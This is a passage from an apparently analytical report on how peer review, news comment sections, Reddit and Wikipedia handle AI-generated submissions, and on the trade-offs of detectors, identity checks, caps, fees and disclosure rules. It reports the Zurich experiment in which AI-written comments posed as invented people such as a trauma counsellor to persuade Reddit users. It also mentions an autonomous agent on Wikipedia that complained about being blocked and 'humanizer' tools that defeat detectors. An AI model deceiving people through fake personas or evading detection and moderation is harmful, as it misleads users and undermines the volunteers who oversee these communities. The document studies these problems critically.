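The rule is based on a model in which the lead author gets 1/*H* of the credit for a paper, or about 44% with five authors. Under equal division, someone who adds four names to every paper could submit ten and get 4.4 papers' worth of credit, more than twice what they would get by writing two alone. Under Shah's rule they could submit four and get only about 1.8, which is less than they would get by writing two alone.

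TMLR uses a more general version of this rule. It gives a professor with many students more room, but every author still needs enough budget left, so a student can lose out because a supervisor has run out.

### Trials of AI in reviewing

The most cautious experiments use AI to help reviewers. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts, and 27% of them revised what they had written. Kim and colleagues report that the revised reviews were longer, and that evaluators who didn't know which reviews had been revised found them more informative.

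Other tools help authors before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICLR gave authors access to the tool for a week in September 2026. When ICML offered it, 35% of the responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. People who chose to use a free tool are likely to rate it favourably, but an hour spent repairing a proof is fairly concrete evidence. Reviewers have less to find if authors fix such gaps before submitting.

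For its 2026 conference, AAAI added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. TMLR started a similar experiment in July, limited to checking whether a paper's claims are sound. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, also lists an AI review among the reviews authors will receive.

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for machine reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Ordinary unpaid reviews would presumably do even worse. Two smaller studies they cite had conflicting results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two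 editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

### Capacity and independent judgement

In the ICML survey, 76% of reviewers who had used a model reported spending less time on reviews, and the same share thought their reviews were better. At a conference with 60,000 papers, replacing one of each paper's four human reviews with an AI review would save 60,000 human reviews. But none of the deployments at AAAI, TMLR or AISTATS replaces a human review. They give authors and editors more to read, and may catch more mistakes, but don't restore much reviewing capacity.

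The main argument against replacing human reviewers with AI is that different people make different mistakes. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they all rely on the same model, which also misses half of such flaws, all four will miss it 50% of the time. An author could also revise a paper until that model reported no more problems, which might improve the paper or merely make it more persuasive.

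Having several independent reviewers adds little if almost all of them miss the same flaw. In an experiment at a large machine learning conference, researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. At that rate, four independent reviewers would all miss it about 95% of the time. This was one flaw in one experiment, so it may not be typical. GPT-4, a much older model than today's, could identify some inserted flaws.

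The case for human judgement is stronger when reviewers assess a paper's importance than when they look for errors. A single model judging 60,000 papers would impose one taste on a whole field. Reviewers in the ICML survey were also warier of letting AI assess a paper's originality and significance than of letting it polish their text. But 54% supported some kind of pilot of machine reviews alongside human ones, while 30% opposed any.

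TMLR's division of labour therefore seems sensible, with AI checking soundness and people deciding the rest. To keep their judgement independent, reviewers would have to finish their own reviews before seeing the AI's, but then it would save them much less time than it could.

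## News comment sections, Reddit and Wikipedia

Unlike journals, which have papers reviewed before publication, news sites, forums and Wikipedia usually publish strangers' writing first and rely on a small staff or volunteers to remove the worst of it later. Generated text makes that work harder, but most of the well-known news sites that closed their comments did so years before ChatGPT.

### News comments

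The main wave of comment section closures came between 2013 and 2016. *Popular Science* turned off its comments in September 2013, blaming trolls and spambots and citing research in which rude comments changed how readers understood a science story. In November 2014, Reuters ended comments on its news stories and the technology site Recode dropped its comments. Both argued that the discussion had moved to social media.

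NPR, the American public radio network, followed in August 2016. It reported that its website had nearly 33 million users and 491,000 comments in July, but that only 19,400 people, or 0.06% of users, had written those comments. The commenting system cost more as comments increased, and in some months it cost twice what NPR had budgeted.

Abuse made moderation more expensive. The Guardian reported in 2016 that its moderators had blocked 1.4 million of the 70 million comments left on its site over ten years. Of the ten regular writers who received the most abuse, eight were women and the other two were black men. A large newspaper can pay moderators, but a small publisher may have none and then has to choose between leaving the abuse up and closing the comments.

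Software has occasionally expanded public input. In 2017 the New York Times had 14 moderators reading about 11,000 comments a day, and it allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles. It then adopted a program that predicts which comments a moderator would reject, and opened more articles to comment.

It is hard to find a news site that has closed its comments since 2023 and named generated text as the reason. Publishers already had enough reasons to close comments before ChatGPT, and *Popular Science* complained about automated posts nine years before its release. The earlier closures also left fewer comment sections for generated text to affect. Generated comments may well have added to moderators' work at some sites.

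### Digg

Digg, a site where people share links and vote on them, is a better candidate. The original launched in 2004, reached 40 million monthly users at its peak, and was broken up and sold in 2012 (Fortune, 2025). Digg's founder Kevin Rose and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it back and opened a new version to the public in January 2026. It shut down two months later, and its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem" (9to5Mac, *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*).

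Spammers had noticed that links from Digg still carried weight in Google's rankings, Mezzell said in his statement, which is excerpted on Slashdot in *Digg Relaunch Fails* (sdinfoserv, 2026). They arrived within hours of the launch. According to The Verge (2026), the company had expected bots, but not so many or such sophisticated ones, and it banned tens of thousands of accounts.

In a post on X that the Daily Dot reproduced, Digg gave a different reason for laying off staff: "We just haven't found the right product-market fit yet." This means roughly that too few people wanted what Digg offered. According to the Slashdot summary, the site was also struggling to gain traction.

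These explanations are compatible, and each problem would have made the other worse. Suppose 20,000 fake accounts get past a site's defences. If the site has ten million real users, the fakes are 0.2% of all accounts. If it has 20,000 real users, they are half, and first-time visitors may reasonably conclude that no real people use the site.

Reddit is still open, though it removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost, more than Digg reported banning in the whole two months it was open. Bots clearly contributed to Digg's closure, but the company's own statements don't clearly show that bots shut down a forum people wanted to use. It is also unclear how much of the problem was generated text. Someone who wants to push a page up Google's results mainly needs accounts, links and votes, which spammers had long before language models.

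### The experiment on r/changemyview

The most notorious use of generated text on Reddit involved very few comments. It took place in r/changemyview, a Reddit community (or subreddit) with 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025, using dozens of accounts, according to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. PC Gamer put the number of comments at more than 1,700, or about 14 a day over four months.

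In some of the comments, the AI posed as an invented person. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To make the comments more persuasive, the researchers also had a second AI read the posting history of the people they were answering and guess their age, race, gender, location and politics.

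The moderators found out only because the researchers told them, as a planned step in the study. The moderators then informed the subreddit's members on 26 April 2025.

The researchers claimed that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's. That is probably less impressive than it sounds, because many people on a forum reply quickly without much hope of changing anyone's mind, whereas every AI comment was a deliberate attempt to persuade, and a researcher reviewed it before it was posted. Some of the AI comments also contained lies. A reader who changes their mind about sexual violence after hearing from a supposed survivor is responding partly to false evidence, so the result can't show how persuasive honest AI-generated arguments would be. The researchers later decided not to publish the study.

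The researchers apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. According to Willison, the moderators replied that other researchers had already studied manipulation by language models extensively without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. The moderators complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said that the principal investigator had received a warning.

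Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). The company learned of it only afterwards and sent the researchers formal legal demands, according to 404 Media.

The moderators of r/changemyview could easily have read fourteen comments a day, but reading them wouldn't have helped much, because nothing in a well-written comment shows whether its author was ever a trauma counsellor. People on the subreddit had always been able to lie about themselves, but language models let a small team do it from dozens of accounts at once, with a different life story for each argument.

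### How moderators find generated posts

Reddit's moderators are volunteers, and most can't read everything in their subreddits. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes two main ways suspicious posts reach them. Members report posts that seem to break the rules, and a program called AutoModerator flags posts that match patterns the moderators have chosen. Both go into a queue for a person to check. This works for insults and crude spam. A polite, relevant generated comment gives members little reason to report it and may not match any pattern, so it may never enter the queue.

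*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 moderators of subreddits that restricted AI-generated content. The moderators looked for signs of AI in the wording and in how an account behaved, but this took a lot of time and often misled them. Some also used detectors, but none was reliable enough to use without human judgment. The moderators were careful about accusing anyone, since a false accusation could drive a member away.

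Not all of the moderators thought the situation was dire, and some felt that once they had stated a clear rule, generated posts were no more threatening than other problem posts. In the summer of 2023, only 4% of subreddits had a rule about AI, though among the largest 1% of subreddits, 20% did. The interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, and models have become much better at writing since then.

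*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) looked at AI-generated replies in subreddits for people recovering from opioid misuse. It warns that some of these replies follow a community's norms superficially and in ways that put people at risk. For example, members might value replies from people who have been through withdrawal, and a chatbot can easily write as if it had. Moderators usually look for posts that break the norms, so they would also have to check some that appear to follow them.

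The best count of generated comments on Reddit, now fairly old, comes from *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), which analysed 51 popular subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. The study used a detector that compares how closely a text and slightly altered versions of it follow a language model's predictions. To avoid false alarms, it counted only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words) that the detector rated as almost certainly generated.

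Overall, generated text was marginal. The table shows the highest monthly share of comments in each type of community.

| Type of community | Highest monthly share | Subreddit | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers | February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.3% | r/askscience | July 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 3.1% | r/funny | May 2023 |
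| Discussion | 1.3% | r/politics | September 2023 |

The true shares could be higher or lower. The length limit excluded about three-quarters of the comments, and the strict threshold surely missed some generated ones. But La Cava and colleagues describe use on r/teenagers as consistently high over a period that began 11 months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the comments flagged there may have been written by people.

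Discussion communities had the lowest shares of AI-generated text, probably because people go there to give their own opinions. Generated comments scored about as well in votes as human ones, and in a few cases better, so readers didn't seem to mind them much. This is a problem for forums that rely on votes to sort good comments from bad.

Generated text has become much more common across the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Reddit's share may be quite different, but the 2023 figures are a poor guide to it now.

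### Reddit's checks on accounts

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced four measures against bots (PPC Land, 2026). Reddit labels permitted automated accounts "[App]", continues to remove spam and unwanted bots, gives users better tools for reporting them, and asks some accounts to prove that a human is behind them.

Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit asks for this verification only in rare cases, when an account seems "fishy" or shows signs of automated posting. The first methods were Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys stored on a person's phone or computer. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The company has also considered using outside services that check biometric data or government ID, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

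Huffman said the aim was to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Government ID is Reddit's least preferred method, but age-verification laws may require the company to use it in Britain, Australia and some US states (Slashdot, *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026).

These checks target automated accounts and, like the human check in the House bill on federal comments, do little about people who paste in a chatbot's text. The Zurich researchers could probably have passed them, since they were real people with phones. Reddit lets each subreddit decide whether its members may post AI-written text, and the subreddit's volunteers have to enforce the decision.

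*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms, found that they mostly extend their existing rules to AI-generated content instead of writing separate ones. This approach is sensible for most abuse, because harassment is still harassment if a model wrote it. It is less useful against AI-generated comments that are civil but posted under a fake identity.

In a later update, Huffman said Reddit's software blocks 23 million spam views a day, according to PPC Land. He also conceded that automated content had become harder to recognise. Reddit has added a barrier for suspicious accounts, but most people can still sign up and post under a made-up name without verification.

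### Speedy deletion on Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles are supposed to rely on published sources, so an editor can look up a citation and check whether the source exists and supports the sentence. Reddit's moderators usually can't do the same for a post that gives an opinion about immigration or tells a story about someone's childhood.

Checking sources is slow, though. At five minutes each, 20 references take an hour and 40 minutes.

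In August 2025 editors of the English-language Wikipedia adopted a policy that lets administrators delete an article at once, without the usual week of discussion, if a language model plainly generated it and nobody reviewed it. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes the two main kinds of evidence: leftover remarks from the chatbot to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and citations that are invented or obviously irrelevant, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science.

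The rule does not require anyone to work out how much of a page a model wrote, which is difficult. A chatbot's remark left in the page is good evidence that nobody read the page properly, because anyone who had would have deleted the remark.

Most signs of AI writing are weaker. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists the most common ones as of October 2026:

- formatting in Markdown, a notation that chatbots often use and Wikipedia doesn't
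- AI-written summaries of the edit
- disclaimers about which sources were available
- vague claims that the subject is connected with something else
- stock phrases stressing how much media coverage the subject has had

Models also tend to replace unusual facts with general praise. In the page's example, the inventor of the first train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". The page warns editors not to simply tidy up such phrases, because that can hide false or unsupported claims.

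None of these signs is enough for speedy deletion by itself, and neither is a high score from a detector. The advice page cites a study in which experts correctly identified 90% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. Most people do far worse, but even for those experts, many flags would be wrong if few articles were generated. If 50 of 1,000 new articles were generated, the experts would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 31 of the 950 that people wrote, so around 40% of the flagged articles would be human work.

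Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of some 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. Wiki Education, a non-profit that runs courses in which people write for Wikipedia, later ran 3,078 articles from its own programmes through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178 (5.8%), according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The articles dated from 2022 onwards, so the share among the newest ones was probably higher.

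Wiki Education also found that generated text often failed verification, meaning that the cited source didn't support the article's claim. The speedy deletion rule does little to help with this, because a false claim with a real and relevant source looks fine until somebody reads the source.

### The ban on generated articles

Editors have tightened the rules several times since. On 24 November 2025 they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a much broader ban on using models to generate or rewrite content in new or existing articles. People may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that it adds no content of its own, and to translate articles from other Wikipedias. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair,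 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the ban.

The stated reasons were that generated text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies and was taking up too much of volunteers' time. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that more and more reports to administrators were about language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed".

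*Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, noted that edits by accounts blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days, a rate that would increase them more than twelvefold in a year. This is some evidence that AI use was growing, but the figure also depends on how many people administrators block, and administrators had presumably become quicker to recognise AI use.

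Editors were also starting to encounter AI agents that edited on their own. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one that admitted it was an AI agent and then complained about being blocked. Editors reported a second suspected agent on 19 March, the day before the ban. The ban's stated reasons, timing and wording all point to generated text as its cause, and no other explanation seems nearly as good.

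Wikipedia's most drastic change was a later guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once editors have established that someone repeatedly used AI, they may undo that person's edits without reviewing each one. The guideline applies to people who are blocked or have mostly stopped editing, and only to edits that fit the pattern of their AI use. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an editor can propose deleting it, and an administrator may delete it if nobody objects within five days.

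Anyone may restore the removed text if they first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. Suppose someone added 300 paragraphs, of which 100 were accurate. The guideline lets volunteers remove all 300 in an afternoon instead of checking each one to find the 200 inaccurate ones, but the 100 accurate paragraphs are lost unless someone restores them. This seems a reasonable trade for an encyclopedia, since a missing paragraph usually does less harm than a false one.

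Wikipedia has also added automatic checks, which, like arXiv's ban, mostly catch careless people. Since December 2025, a filter has looked for possible generated text, and since September 2026, another has looked for citations that a chatbot may have supplied. That same month, English Wikipedia's visual editor began warning people who paste in text that contains a chatbot's hidden markers.

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. The German edition adopted a comprehensive ban on AI-generated articles with almost two-thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

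### What anonymous editors can still do

People can still edit most Wikipedia articles without an account. Since November 2025, the English edition has given each logged-out editor a temporary account name instead of publishing their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Only administrators and some other trusted editors can see the address. The change protects anonymous editors' privacy and is unrelated to generated text.

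Wikipedia has long locked individual pages that attract vandalism, and its advice page on signs of AI writing is locked to new and unregistered editors until September 2027. Anonymous editors also can't publish a new article directly on the English edition, but that restriction dates from 2005, so it wasn't a response to language models.

They can still submit a draft, which a volunteer reads before deciding whether to publish it. This makes submitting a draft much more like submitting to a magazine or a preprint server than like editing the rest of Wikipedia. During the 2025 debate on speedy deletion, one of these volunteers complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts" written with AI.

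## How well the barriers work and whom they keep out

Wikipedia's rules against generated text work only if editors can recognise it, and arXiv's cap works only if people can't easily open extra accounts. Other barriers have similar weak points. A barrier may stop one problem but not another, and each one keeps out, or at least inconveniences, some people who have done nothing wrong.

### Detectors

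Suppose 10,000 submissions arrive, and a detector catches 90% of the generated ones and wrongly flags 1% of those that people wrote.

| Generated submissions | Caught | Missed | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 10 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 100 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 50 | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but when only 1% of submissions are generated, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. An institution therefore can't tell how much to trust a flag without a rough idea of what share of its submissions are generated.

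The best commercial detectors now do better than this on text that a person wrote without help. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a short prompt. When the models imitated an author's style from five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human-written and 200 generated texts.

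Even with no errors in 495 passages, the false alarm rate could still be about 0.6%, or 60 people in every 10,000. The passages were also around 500 words long and came from well-known writers, so they provide little evidence about the error rate for three-sentence comments from people writing in a second language.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts how seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The better commercial detectors seem to have largely fixed this problem. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, and false alarms were no more common for international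 applicants or people who had taken English tests than for others.

Free detectors, by contrast, vary widely in how often they flag human writing as AI-generated. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 openly available ones on academic manuscripts that second-language authors had written before ChatGPT. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and six of the detectors flagged at least 88% of the manuscripts. Corrections by a human editor raised one detector's false alarm rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. A volunteer project that can't afford a commercial detector could easily pick a very unreliable one.

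Even good detectors have trouble with human-written text that a model has edited. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) reports that Pangram flagged 43% of human texts, and GPTZero 65%, after an older model made "extremely minor" changes to them. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and Jari, 2025) found that the best commercial detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 12% after certain models slightly polished the articles.

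Newer versions have the same problem. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. The detectors flagged none of the originals from 2013–2015. After a model had reworked the abstracts, they flagged 38% to 80%, depending on the detector and the period. When the researchers put the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises generated text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. An honest author who asks a chatbot to improve their English is therefore much more likely to be flagged than a cheat who uses a humanizer. However, the researchers had asked the model to improve the prose, not merely correct the grammar, so some institutions would consider many of the flags on the reworked abstracts correct.

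Detectors that treat AI-polished text as a separate category may help. In a test by its own developers, *SnapJudge* (2026) classed at most 3% of AI-polished peer reviews as AI-generated and detected at least 90% of reviews written by a model.

People who are wrongly flagged have little evidence to support an appeal. A plagiarism checker shows the passage that someone supposedly copied, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. The paper also raises the concern that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for that of AI, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

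Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions set a detector's threshold according to how much they mind false alarms and missed AI text. Clarkesworld can tolerate quite a few false alarms because they only delay a story, but a conference that bans people for a year can tolerate almost none.

The people who run most open channels need to know whether a submission is true or useful, and even a perfect detector of AI-generated text can't show that. It would have flagged many of the correct reports that the curl project received in 2026.

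### Identity checks

Checking who sent a submission helps stop one person from posing as thousands, and sometimes helps stop people from submitting in someone else's name. The main methods of checking prove different things.

| Check | What it proves | How people get round it | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Someone controls the address | Opening many addresses | Very few people |
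| Government ID | The sender's legal name | Forged or stolen documents | People without documents, and critics who need anonymity |
| Vouching | An established member trusts the sender | Trading or selling endorsements | Newcomers without contacts |
| Personhood credential | The sender is one real person | Renting or borrowing credentials | People without the required document or device |

Government ID has the longest record. South Korea began requiring people to use their real names for online comments in 2007, after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on abuse. Its Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in 2012 because fear of punishment discouraged people from dissenting (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The benefits seem to have been small. In a study by the country's communications regulator, the policy reduced malicious comments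 by only 0.9% (cited in Poynter, 2012). Hackers also attacked the websites, presumably to steal the identity data the sites now held.

The Korean law targeted abuse, which people are evidently willing to commit under their own names. An ID requirement would probably work better against someone who wants to post 10,000 times, because they would need 10,000 identities. In December 2022 the same court ruled 5–4 that public institutions could still require real names on their own message boards (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*). People are most likely to criticise officials on these boards.

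Personhood credentials are meant to provide the benefit of ID without revealing a person's name. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe how they would work. An issuer, such as a government office, would check, perhaps by looking at a passport, that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. It would then put a credential on the person's phone.

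When the person comments on a docket, the phone sends a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also supplies a pseudonym that stays the same on that website but differs on every other. The agency can therefore spot a second comment from the same person without learning who they are, and the issuer can't see where anyone has used a credential.

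A limit of one comment per credential would have stopped the student who sent over 7 million comments to the FCC under invented names. Like the human check in the House bill, it would do little about real supporters who send generated letters. It also wouldn't entirely prevent false attribution, because a credential hides its holder's name, so the holder could still sign one comment with somebody else's name.

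People can also hand their credential to a program or rent it out. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which proposes a system of this kind based on official digital wallets, acknowledges that the system can make renting cost money but can't prevent it. That may be enough in many cases. If people charge $5 to lend a credential, 20,000 fake comments cost $100,000 instead of almost nothing. That would deter a hobbyist but might not deter an industry fighting an expensive rule. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that limits per person work only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

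Credentials would exclude some people entirely. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of around 850 million people without an official identity document, though an issuer could use other evidence. The wallet in *Clear Human Web* would be unavailable to residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device, and the state could cut someone off by revoking their identity data.

A credential would leave anonymous critics better off than a real-name rule, but only if they trust the mathematics meant to hide their identity. Someone who wants to report misconduct at an agency may not trust a credential issued by the same government, however well it works. Adler and colleagues also warn that readers may dismiss comments from people without a credential, and that a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents.

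The best known of the existing commercial versions is World ID, which uses biometric checks and comes from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Adler and two of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, but the paper doesn't endorse any particular system. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money will help to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that by October it had also moved into banking and the verification of AI agents.

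### Caps

A cap on submissions per person discourages weak papers without charging a fee, because each one uses up a place that a better paper could have had. It controls volume only when a few people submit a large share of the papers.

The cap on grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, seems well aimed. Since September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher per calendar year, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*. Under the same policy, it refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. NIH said it had seen individual researchers submitting large numbers of applications, according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. The cap affected about 1.3% of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers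 to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*.

A limit that 98.7% of applicants never reach harms few people, but it also doesn't stop those applicants from each sending two applications instead of one. arXiv's total reached a record in the first month of its own cap. A lower limit would reduce the total further, but it would also restrict people who work fast and junior colleagues whose supervisors have reached their limit.

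### Fees and deposits

Conference and journal fees are fairly new, but courts have charged people for much longer. From July 2013, people in Britain had to pay £390 to bring the simplest kinds of claim against an employer in an employment tribunal, and £1,200 for the rest, such as unfair dismissal. One aim was to deter claims without merit.

Claims fell by around 70% after employment tribunal fees were introduced, according to Mondaq. If the fees had mainly kept out bad claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Quashes Employment Tribunal Fees* reports that the government's own review found a consistently lower share of successful claims than before. Other things may have affected the outcomes too, but the fees weren't a good test of merit.

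Employment tribunal fees most deterred claims for small sums and claims for something other than money, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The court struck down the fees because they prevented access to justice. A waiver covered people with low incomes and savings below about £3,000, but households on low to middle incomes still had to give up an acceptable standard of living to pay.

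This suggests that a fee on public comments would deter individuals but not companies with millions at stake. People who comment on a rule usually don't stand to gain money from it personally, so they resemble the claimants whom the tribunal fees deterred most.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, has upheld much lower fees. Ireland charged €20 to comment on a planning application to a local authority and €45 to comment on an appeal. The European Commission objected that this obstructed people on low incomes. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the court found the fees too low to be an obstacle and accepted that they reflected the cost of processing comments. It added that a fee high enough to obstruct participation would be unlawful. The court reasoned from the size of the fees without relying on a count of people who had stayed away, so the case doesn't show how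 many people the fees deterred.

A $20 fee on each of the 20,000 emails to Southern California's air regulator would have come to $400,000, which might well have stopped the campaign. The fee would probably also have stopped most of the residents who normally write. A worldwide fee is even less fair, because $20 is less than an hour's pay for many American programmers but about a week's income for an average person in the poorest countries.

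A refundable deposit is more promising in theory than a flat fee, which costs every sender the same. Suppose each sender puts down $20 and gets it back if the reader considers the submission sound. An expert whose submissions fail 10% of the time loses $2 on average, and someone whose submissions fail 95% of the time loses $19. In Spence's terms, the deposit again makes sending much cheaper for the people the reader wants to hear from.

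Deposits make extra work for the reader, which is why Stenberg didn't want them at curl. An institution that keeps the lost deposits also has a reason to judge harshly, though it could avoid this by giving them to charity. People without $20 to spare can't take part even if they are sure to get it back, and a newcomer who doubts their own work may not risk it. There is little evidence on how deposits would work in an open channel. Removing a reward, as curl did, burdens honest senders less, but few channels offer one.

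### Disclosure rules

Disclosure rules require people to state how they used AI. They don't reduce the number of submissions, but if people obeyed them, they could help readers decide what to check.

Very few authors visibly disclose their use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had policies on AI, most of which required disclosure. But when they examined the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) explicitly disclosed any use. The use of AI grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Some authors may have told the editor privately, but that is unlikely to explain why so few papers disclosed it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) notes that visible disclosure is rising, though from this very low level.

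Some of the rules are hard to follow. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 computer science conferences, most of them borrowed from the field's main societies. None of the societies' policies specified what details to give. An author who had a chatbot fix three sentences may not know whether to disclose it.

Authors also worry about how a disclosure will make them look, according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), and the admissions data suggest they have reason to. The programme banned AI and made applicants sign a statement that they hadn't used it, yet 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written. Isley and colleagues adjusted for test scores, age and hundreds of other measures, and found that each such essay in the two previous years lowered an applicant's chance of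 admission by about 1.5 percentage points. The admissions office wasn't using a detector, so readers had presumably noticed the style themselves.

In an experiment, admissions officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had actually written them. The officers were only moderately good at identifying AI-written essays. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, they would rate the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time.

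These applicants had broken a rule and hidden it, so the study doesn't directly test how readers treat people who disclose a permitted use. But if readers dislike AI-written text, someone who discloses it is certain to be penalized, while someone who stays quiet has a fair chance of avoiding that. People writing in a second language would be affected most. In 2025, 69% of the international applicants had submitted an AI-written essay, compared with 39% of the Americans.

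A journal could reduce the penalty by showing reviewers the disclosure only after they have scored the paper. That would remove one reason to hide AI use, though it would also stop reviewers from using the disclosure to decide what to check.

### Sorting by machine

When a model sorts submissions, people have a reason to write whatever it scores highly. For a few cents, a campaign can have a chatbot score a draft, revise it, and repeat this until the score stops rising. The campaign doesn't need to know which model the agency uses if different models give high scores to similar writing. A farmer who writes a single blunt paragraph about a drainage ditch won't do any of this, so that comment may rank below hundreds of well-structured letters that add nothing.

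The greatest loss would be unusual submissions, because a sorting model learns what a good submission looks like from earlier ones. Suppose the model passes 500 of 10,000 comments to officials, and ten of the 10,000 contain a fact that would change the rule. If the model rejects five of those ten because they look odd, officials who check a random 200 of the 9,500 rejected comments would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one of the five. They would be much more likely to notice if the model were rejecting a common type of good comment.

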